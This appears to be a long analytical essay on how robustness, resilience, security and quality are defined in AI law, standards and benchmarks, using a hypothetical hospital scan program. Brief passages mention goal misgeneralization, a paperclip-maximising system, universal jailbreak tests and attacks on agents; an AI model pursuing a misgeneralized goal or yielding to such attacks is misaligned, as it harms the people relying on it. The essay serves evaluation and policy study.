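Naming the target precisely removes much of the confusion. The CoinRun agent is robust if the target is reaching the end of the level, but not if it is collecting the coin. The hospital could set the target as "doctors read every urgent scan within an hour". Its queue program would then fail the first test that included patients from the new clinic, though someone would still have to think to include them.

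A goal can be stable and still be bad. Hubinger's example of a badly chosen objective is maximising the number of paperclips. A system trained on this objective that pursued it competently everywhere would be robust by all three of his definitions, but it would also be dangerous. "Alignment" is a better word than "robustness" for whether the goal is right.

Goals are also hard to measure. Mikulik admitted there was no obvious way to measure either of his axes, and the two parts of the CoinRun network had different goals. Until someone can measure goals reliably, the term "objective robustness" will imply more precision than the evidence supports.

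Langosco and colleagues originally called their finding an "objective robustness failure" and later switched to "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards. The new name is also clearer to outsiders, who wouldn't mistake it for a drop in accuracy. "Robust" is still useful for claiming that an aligned system stays aligned under stated changes, including changes in its own ability, but it can't replace the claim that the system is aligned.

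## The four terms in law and public institutions

Official texts distinguish robustness, resilience and security differently, which affects what companies have to test. Three influential texts come from the European Union, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act sets out ethical principles and makes some of them binding for high-risk systems, which include many used in healthcare, education and policing. The official text of one binding rule, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle but does not define any of the three terms.

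Under the robustness duty, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, may use backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs feed into its later inputs. For example, a program that learned from its own past diagnoses could reinforce its mistakes.

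Under the cybersecurity duty, a system must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists poisoned training data, tampered components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

Both duties therefore require resilience, but they differ in whether somebody caused the problem on purpose. This puts the panda picture under cybersecurity, although ISO/IEC 25059 lists adversarial inputs under robustness. Insiders are harder to classify, because a radiographer who is authorised to use the hospital's program and deliberately alters a scan is not obviously an "unauthorised third party".

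The Act applies "robustness" to the products a company sells and "quality" to how the company works, since Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system.

### When the duties apply

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as marking exams, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This first set of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The hospital's diagnosis program would normally fall under the later date, because Annex I covers medical devices.

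The European Parliament and Council said the delay was mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late. *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026), by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, stresses that the new dates are fixed. The duties should therefore start even if the standards are late again.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier can also keep selling new copies of an exempt model, which could discourage improvements. A company that left its 2027 diagnosis program unchanged could still sell it to private hospitals in 2029 without meeting Article 15, while a competitor that redesigned its program to handle more scanners would have to comply. Medical device law would still apply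 to both.

### The NIST framework and the OECD principle

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Its section on these terms, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), places robustness under "valid and reliable", which it treats as the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. This makes NIST's concept of robustness close to quality, because the section takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, a quality management standard, which defines it as objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for its intended use.

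NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", a weaker requirement than the "any circumstances" of ISO/IEC 25059. NIST adds that a robust system should also minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. These two aims can conflict. For example, a program that rejects scans from an unfamiliar machine has not maintained its performance, but it may well have minimised harm.

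NIST puts security and resilience under a separate heading and describes resilience in two ways. It first says that a resilient system withstands unexpected events, or keeps its functions and degrades safely when it has to. In the next paragraph, it describes resilience as the ability to return to normal afterwards. If the hospital's staff take over from a failed program, the hospital is immediately resilient in the first sense, but in the second only once the program works again. NIST also makes resilience part of security, so recovering from a flooded server room counts as security even though nobody attacked the hospital. NIST is revising the framework and could usefully choose one of the two definitions.

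The OECD's much shorter *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* calls for AI systems that work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions", without posing unreasonable risks. It also calls for ways to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. The accompanying explanation defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks, so a robust system must also handle attacks. The principle never mentions resilience, though "overcome" may be meant to include recovery.

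### One broken scanner under three texts

Suppose a worn detector in the hospital's scanner adds faint stripes to every image, and the program starts to miss tumours. The table shows where three cases fall under each text: this problem, an intruder adding the same stripes, and the hospital switching the program off.

| Event | EU AI Act | NIST framework | OECD principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worn detector adds stripes | Robustness, as a fault in the system's surroundings | Robustness, and also resilience if the fault was unexpected | Robustness, as an adverse condition |
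| An intruder adds the same stripes | Cybersecurity | Security | Robustness, as a digital security risk |
| Staff switch the program off and read the scans themselves | Robustness, through a backup plan | Resilience, as safe degradation | The ability to override a system |

The first two events produce the same images, so one test on striped scans would show how the program handles both. They need different remedies, though, because regular maintenance would deal with the worn detector but not with an intruder. When the stripes first appear, the hospital may not know which problem it has.

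The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity is often only a matter of classification, because a provider subject to Article 15 has to meet both duties anyway. But it can change the evidence a company needs. Some high-risk AI systems can meet Article 15's cybersecurity duty by meeting the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is a cybersecurity law despite its name. The Omnibus repeats this rule to make it easier to find. The maker of exam-monitoring software might use the rule to show that the software is protected against tampering with the webcam feed. The same paperwork would not show that the software works with a scratched webcam, which is a matter of robustness.

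### The charge that the Act is too vague

Tamponi and colleagues argue that Article 15 sets goals without metrics or acceptable limits. The Act leaves these details to harmonised standards, which companies may choose to follow. A company that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal duty. But when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of ways to assess neural networks.

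Like Freiesleben and Grote, they hold that a robustness claim has to specify what must stay stable and under which changes.

Their first question, "robustness of what", is about which kind of performance must stay stable. A video filter for children should block some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out. A shop may accept false alarms if its system catches most thieves. If a disturbance makes both systems miss more of their targets, the same loss of overall accuracy could mean very different amounts of harm.

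The second question, "robustness to what", is about which disturbances the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues note that a self-driving car needs protection from deliberate attacks, while a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not. They identify three things that determine the answer, which they call contextual drivers:

- The use case covers the field, the task and the conditions of use. A program that reads body scans may have to cope with different scanners, radiation doses and patient sizes.
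- The data matters because blur affects images, while typing errors affect text. Poor data can also make a model look more robust than it is.
- The model matters because some designs and training methods leave it more sensitive to disturbances. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, can raise accuracy but make some models easier to attack.

The third driver should probably affect only how testers look for failures, not which failures count. Patients need the same protection whichever network the supplier chooses. If the choice of network also determined the requirements, a supplier could change what it had to prove by switching networks.

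To show how much context matters, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that read medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital to spot signs of tuberculosis, then tested it on American X-rays.

This comparison shows only what the researchers chose to test, so it is limited evidence of what each hospital needs. Tissue classifiers can also fail without an attacker, as in the earlier example of a move to a second scanner, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray, so both hospitals may need both kinds of test. The comparison does support the charge of vagueness, though, because two suppliers could each call their program robust and offer entirely different evidence.

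### Standards in layers

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles and adding standards for particular fields. A healthcare standard, for example, would list the disturbances medical systems may face, with their causes and possible remedies, for each stage of a system's life. Providers would use it to decide what to test.

European standards bodies would also maintain a public collection of recommended tests, benchmarks and "sandboxes", where companies can try out systems under official supervision. Providers could propose new methods and report what had worked. The recommendations could then change faster than the standards, which matters because a benchmark can become obsolete within months.

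For the hospital, the general standard might require the supplier to state a target, a list of disturbances and a tolerance. The healthcare standard would add the make of scanner to that list, and the shared collection would point to suitable test images. This would make it much harder for the supplier to choose an easy test.

The proposal has two weak points. The researchers want an exhaustive list of disturbances for each field but concede that nobody can identify every risk. Providers also have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to check their suggestions.

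### The case for a general law

Article 15 itself should not contain all this detail, because it covers both exam marking and medical diagnosis, which need different thresholds, and because laws are slow to change. A general standard is also easier to maintain than dozens of separate ones, which is partly why the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, prefers a small number of general requirements, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary.

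A general duty can also cover failures that nobody listed, which matters most for extreme inputs. If the law named five scanner faults, a supplier whose program failed because of a sixth could say it had followed the law. A duty to be "as resilient as possible" lets a regulator ask whether the supplier should have prepared for the sixth.

The European Parliament and Council have already moved some detail into sector-specific laws. They removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where a sector's own law gives equal protection.

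These are good reasons to keep the law general, and Tamponi and colleagues don't propose to rewrite it. Their main complaint is about the standards, and on that point they have the better argument. The standards bodies were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025, and the delay became one of the official reasons for postponing the duties. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029 Part 3 partly answers the complaint by requiring testers to describe the domain and justify their thresholds, but it covers only neural networks.

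Moving the detail into standards also limits what the public can read, because copyright restricts access to them. A patient may be able to read that a program must be robust, but not how anyone decided that it was.

### The renamed institutes

Governments have also renamed bodies that test AI. On 14 February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change".

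In this announcement, "security" mostly meant protecting the public from people who misuse AI, not protecting AI systems from attackers. The meaning of "safety" has broadened, which helps explain why a government might want a different word. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), safety engineers traditionally dealt with unacceptable risks to health, property and the environment. In AI, the term has spread to systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. But "security" is a poor way to restore the older, narrower meaning, because that meaning included accidents.

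The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made a similar criticism. It compared focusing on misuse to worrying only about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the plane. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raised a different concern in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), warning that superficial checks made in the name of security could approve systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, separate from industry partnerships. The UK had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name.

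The first criticism applies better to the announcement than to the institute's full remit. Ten days later, in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to addressing this. If the institute fulfils that role, it will publish research on models that go wrong without an attacker, even though its name refers to security.

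The US made a larger change in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" without replacing it with "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would develop voluntary standards, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. It would also oppose foreign regulation that the US considered burdensome.

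Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

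At first the evidence mostly supported MacKenzie. CAISI kept publishing research on how people hijack AI agents, which it had already studied under its old name. That has since changed. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of its senior officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

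Some work connected with the centre still appears. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that Scale released in October. But a company's benchmark does not replace a public body's own findings. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

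The publications stopped more than a year after the first renaming removed "safety" from the name, so that renaming is unlikely to be the main cause. A reader can judge whether such a body still does safety work by what it publishes and who controls it.

### Resilience as a property of society

Some official texts apply "resilience" to more than the AI system. NIST says that the "ecosystems" in which people use AI can be resilient too. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses the resilience of society. It says societies should also be able to absorb harm and recover, because safeguards on AI systems are expected to miss some incidents. Its suggestions include stronger critical infrastructure and tools that detect AI-generated content.

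This is a different target from the one in Article 15. Suppose criminals use a program that imitates voices to trick 1,000 people a month into sending them money. The program imitates voices as its developers intended, so it has not failed. If banks hold large transfers for a day and 70% of the victims cancel in time, 300 people still lose money. If the developer instead blocks half of the attempts, 500 people lose money. Using both measures reduces the number to 150, so there is a good case for combining them.

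The developer pays for blocking misuse, while banks and their customers, including customers who have never used the program, bear the cost and delay of held transfers. Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient, but it doesn't require anyone to make society resilient to them. A government that relies on societal resilience has to decide separately who will build it and who will pay.

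## How each term changes what is measured

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three programs that diagnose patients from scans. It measures each program's accuracy on ordinary scans and its largest drop in accuracy over a list of disturbances, such as blur and unfamiliar scanners. It then exposes all three to a shock that is not on the list and tracks their recovery. Finally, it hires an attacker who adapts to each program's defences.

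After the shock, A loses 40 points of accuracy and recovers evenly over 10 one-day steps. B loses 20 points and takes 60 steps to recover, and C loses 30 points and takes 30. When recovery is even, the total loss is half the initial drop multiplied by the number of steps, so A loses ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 point-steps. At 100 scans a day, one point-step is one extra wrong diagnosis.

| Term | Measure | A | B | C | Best |
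|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Ordinary accuracy | 99.5% | 98% | 96% | A |
| Robustness | Largest drop over the listed disturbances | 9.5 points | 3 points | 6 points | B |
| Resilience | Loss after the unlisted shock | 200 point-steps | 600 point-steps | 450 point-steps | A |
| Security | Attacker's success rate | 30% | 50% | 5% | C |

Four advisers could agree on every number in this table and still recommend three different programs.

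Ordinary accuracy does not reflect anything too rare to affect the average. The hospital could include all four measures in a quality requirement, but if it includes only the first, it will buy A, whose accuracy fell to 59.5% after the shock.

The largest drop in accuracy doesn't reflect the starting level or how long the drop lasts. A and C are both 90% accurate under their worst listed disturbance, but A's drop is larger because it started from a higher accuracy. B had the smallest drop even after the unlisted shock, but it recovered so slowly that it made three times as many extra errors as A.

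The total loss after a shock does not show how bad the worst day was. If the hospital has to close its scanning service whenever accuracy falls below 70%, the service could stay open only with B. The attacker's success rate does not measure how often anyone will attack or how much harm a successful attack would do.

### How a ranking can reverse

Changing the domain is the easiest way to reverse the robustness ranking. Suppose A's 9.5-point drop comes from heavy blur, and its next largest drop is 2 points. If the hospital removes heavy blur from the list, A becomes the most robust program. If the hospital instead adds a scanner on which B loses 12 points, B comes last.

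The resilience ranking depends on when the hospital stops measuring.

| Measurement stops after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 150 | 96 | 138 |
| 10 steps | 200 | 183 | 250 |
| 30 steps | 200 | 450 | 450 |
| 60 steps | 200 | 600 | 450 |

B looks best until about step 11. At step 10, B has the lower total even though A is already back to normal and B is still almost 17 points below its usual accuracy.

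Measured security depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If the success rates in the example are for a single attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries C 14 times has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. This is about the same as the chance for one attempt on B, so two testers who allow different numbers of attempts could find B and C equally secure. With equal numbers of attempts, C stays ahead as long as attempts are independent. But if C relies on a filter that is hard to get past, and everything behind the filter is easy to fool, a patient attacker might succeed more often against C than against A.

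Whether a system counts as secure can depend on how much time the attacker has. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading AI systems released six months apart. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method of getting a system to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They needed 10 minutes for one system and over 7 hours for the other. An attacker with only an hour would have broken one system, while an attacker with a day would have broken both.

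Some testers therefore report the attacker's cost instead of a success rate. FAR AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates this cost in dollars, and its estimates differ by more than a hundredfold across four models. Success rates also depend on the type of attack. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, the rates for 8 of 15 models changed by more than 15 points, some up and some down, when attackers had several conversation turns instead of one.

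### A large study of robustness and resilience

The programs in the example were invented to have different strengths, so whether real systems differ in the same way has to be tested. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using teams of agents that learn a shared task by trial and reward. The 18 tasks included stacking blocks with two robot hands, flying small drones in formation, controlling traffic and regulating voltage in a power network. All the tasks ran in simulators based on real robots or real data.

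The researchers used 13 kinds of uncertainty, or disturbance. Six affected what the agents observed, six affected their actions, and one changed the environment, for example by adding obstacles. Some disturbances were random and others were chosen to do harm. Those in observations or actions affected either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly.

They also made 34 variants of the models by changing one training setting at a time, and trained each variant with five random seeds, which produced 3,060 trained teams. They evaluated each team 27 times (once without disturbance, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience), for a total of 82,620 experiments.

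In slightly simplified notation, their two formulas are:

robustness = E over u from U, E over s₀ [ Σ γᵗ rₜ, while u continues ]

resilience = E over u from U, E over s_u [ Σ γᵗ rₜ, after u has stopped ]

E means an average, and u is a disturbance drawn from a set U. The reward at step t is rₜ, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For robustness, a team starts in an ordinary state, s₀, and the disturbance continues throughout. For resilience, the team starts in s_u, the state the disturbance left it in, with no further disturbance. If wind blows a drone off course, robustness is how well it flies in the wind, and resilience is how well it flies once the wind has dropped. This version of resilience leaves out what the team lost during the disturbance. The area between two performance curves would include that loss.

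Under mild disturbance, teams that did well in ordinary conditions also tended to be robust and resilient. Both links weakened as the disturbances became more severe. The correlation between severity and this weakening was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Under severe disturbance, robustness and resilience were also only weakly related to each other.

Part of the link under mild disturbance follows from the formulas. Suppose two teams score 100 and 80 points in ordinary conditions, and a mild disturbance lowers their scores by 3 points and 1 point. Their robustness scores are 97 and 79, so the better team also counts as more robust. If robustness were measured by the drop, as in the example of the three programs, the weaker team would count as more robust. A study that used drops might therefore have found a much weaker link. The formulas do not guarantee any link under severe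 disturbance, so the weak link found there is more informative.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably carry over to another. A team that coped with disturbed actions might fail when its observations were disturbed, and one that coped with small disturbances to every agent might fail when a single agent was disturbed more strongly. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, which is a little too strong, because their statistical tests show only that correlations were lower between kinds than within them. A learning method that keeps adding noise to actions during training did best against disturbed actions, while two others did better against disturbed observations.

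Two drone tasks illustrate how a system can be robust or resilient without being both. In one, the drones could not hold their positions during the disturbance but reached their goals once it stopped, so they were resilient but not robust. In the other, they coped with extra obstacles but did badly after the obstacles were gone. (The paper's headings for these two cases appear to be swapped.) The second case is a doubtful example of poor resilience, because the failure seems to have been caused by an unfamiliar starting position rather than any damage from the disturbance. The drones began the recovery test unusually close to their goal, accelerated too hard and overshot it.

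Both formulas average over disturbances, so a team can score well overall and still collapse under one disturbance. Freiesleben and Grote's definition would count that collapse as a failure. In their environment test, Li and colleagues instead report the worst of 50 runs, and they found some of their other disturbances by searching for harmful ones.

Ordinary performance, robustness and resilience can improve together. Choosing the best training settings for each task raised ordinary performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. The researchers selected the settings using the same measures they then reported, which probably inflates the gains. But settings chosen this way also improved all three when applied to a training method designed for robustness.

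### Evidence from language models

These results apply to language models only in a limited way. The agents in Li and colleagues' study are small networks, by default with two layers of 128 units, trained from scratch on one task with an exact numerical reward. A language model learns from a huge range of text and can try to work out what went wrong. The study is good evidence that robustness and resilience can vary separately, and its method of testing the same system both during and after a disturbance is useful. But the study cannot show how closely the properties are related in language models, or which training settings would improve them.

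Several studies have measured two or more of these properties in language models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They defined robustness as accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1, so a model's high ordinary accuracy does not by itself raise its robustness score. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only slightly.

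This is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. Most models already scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, so those scores had little room to improve. The tool test also seems to have been easy. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but according to the researchers' pseudocode, the testing software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If so, a fault reached the model in only about 2% of calls. Rewording the instructions separated the models much more clearly.

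The consistency measure gives a model that always fails a task the same score as one that always succeeds. If a model completes a task in a share p of runs, its score is (2p − 1)². Success in three runs out of five scores 0.04, while failure in all five scores 1, the maximum. Robustness has a similar weakness, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust.

Other tests also found that more capable models were not reliably more robust. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on scientific problems and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy sometimes lost more accuracy under disturbance. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Developers' effort on defences seemed to matter more.

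A trade-off can also appear in a small group of models when none exists. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared measures of how well models recognise harmless behaviour and how well they avoid harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. The eight models in the scientific test can therefore show that a capable model may be fragile, but not that capability makes models fragile.

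Language models that are robust to one disturbance are not reliably robust to another, as was true of the teams in Li and colleagues' study. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score text, including the reward models used in training. Defences against swapped words did not reliably protect against inserted passages, or vice versa, although some training against insertions helped reward models withstand swaps.

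The evidence on recovery is mixed, partly because studies use different errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents corrected a substantial share of their own errors, typically within two steps. But in the scientific test, planted errors that had spread beyond the turn where they first took effect were much more likely to persist than to disappear. *AgentPerturb* (2026) suggests one reason is that agents rarely question altered inputs.

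A test's design can determine whether recovery is possible. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of badly formed tool requests, but never from faults that produced text with no valid action. The benchmark ends a run as soon as a turn makes no progress, so agents had no chance to recover from those faults. The power-grid experiment had a related problem, because a blackout ended the measurement.

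A measure of recovery can also give a high score when nothing recovers. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that check whether independent runs agree on the best action after a failure. If every action fails, all the actions tie for best and the runs agree perfectly. An average success rate can hide the tasks that a method harmed. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), a method for deciding when to refresh an agent's outdated information raised success by 3 percentage points over 300 episodes, a net gain of nine successes, but refreshing rescued some tasks and harmed others.

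Even two measures of resilience can give different results. *ProtocolBench* (2025) tested teams of language models on four communication protocols by crashing some of the models. Recovery took about 8 seconds with every protocol, but the teams kept between 81% and 99% of their earlier ability to find answers, by a rough measure, depending on the protocol.

The names of these tests do not reliably describe what they measure. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap" for each model, defined as the difference between its scores in ordinary use and under attack. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. The gap measures how much a model's score drops under attack, which belongs under security or robustness, and does not measure recovery.

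### Is one combined score defensible?

The hospital can buy only one program, so it has to turn four results into one choice. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) argues for a single score for this reason, but objects to a plain average because it doesn't account for what the user cares about.

A plain average can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the hospital gives each program four scores out of 100. Three are simple: ordinary accuracy, 100 minus the largest drop, and 100 minus the attacker's success rate. For resilience, the hospital has to decide how large a loss scores zero.

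| Loss that scores zero | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 point-steps | 81.7 | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| 1,000 point-steps | 85.0 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| 2,000 point-steps | 87.5 | 78.8 | 90.6 |

A ranks first on the first scale, ties with C on the second and ranks below C on the third, and nothing about the programs explains the difference.

Averaging makes even less sense when the component scores move in opposite directions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined a combination of three tests of when models refuse requests. Two reward refusing harmful requests, and the third measures refusals of harmless ones. The average correlation between the tests was −0.18 until the researchers reversed one of the scores.

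A combined score also depends on the mix of cases, as *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out. Suppose a cautious model handles 99% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones correctly, while a permissive model handles 85% and 99%. If one request in ten is harmful, the permissive model scores 97.6% overall and the cautious one 81.9%. If nine in ten are harmful, the cautious model scores 97.1% and the permissive one 86.4%. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the scoring method affected safety estimates more than the choice of test questions did, and that rankings near the middle were unstable.

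Some designers add a veto to stop good scores from hiding a bad one. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores, each out of 100, but caps the overall score at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or less. With equal weights, an agent that scored 95 on the other nine measures would get 30 overall if it scored 29.9 on security, but 88.5 if it scored 30. The veto is better than nothing, but an agent that scores 30 on security probably shouldn't get 88.5 overall.

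Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score has the same problem. It is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, which ranges from 0.25 to 1. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks. Rare violations are also hard to find with so few tasks. If an agent completed each of the 26 airline tasks five times without a violation, the 3/n rule would still give an upper bound of about 2.3% on its violation rate, even if repeated runs were independent.

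A more defensible approach is to set a minimum standard for each property and compare only the systems that meet them all. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting these standards before testing and keeping the measures separate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends maximising usefulness while placing explicit limits on risk. If the hospital accepts at most a 7-point drop and a 10% attack success rate, only C qualifies. If it also requires 97% ordinary accuracy, no system qualifies and it should keep looking, even though an average would still rank one of them first.

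When several systems qualify, a single score is reasonable if it uses a meaningful unit, and the hospital could use expected errors. In a year with one unlisted shock and no other trouble, A would make about 383 errors, B 1,330 and C 1,910. If a successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, C becomes the best choice once the hospital expects more than about 61 attempts a year. With no attackers, B becomes the best choice if each program faces its worst listed disturbance on more than about 146 days a year.

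Any of the three programs can win, but the result now depends on facts about the hospital that its staff can estimate and debate. Their estimates will be poor for shocks nobody has seen, and an expected total can still hide a very unlikely catastrophe. The hospital therefore needs the minimums as well as the score.
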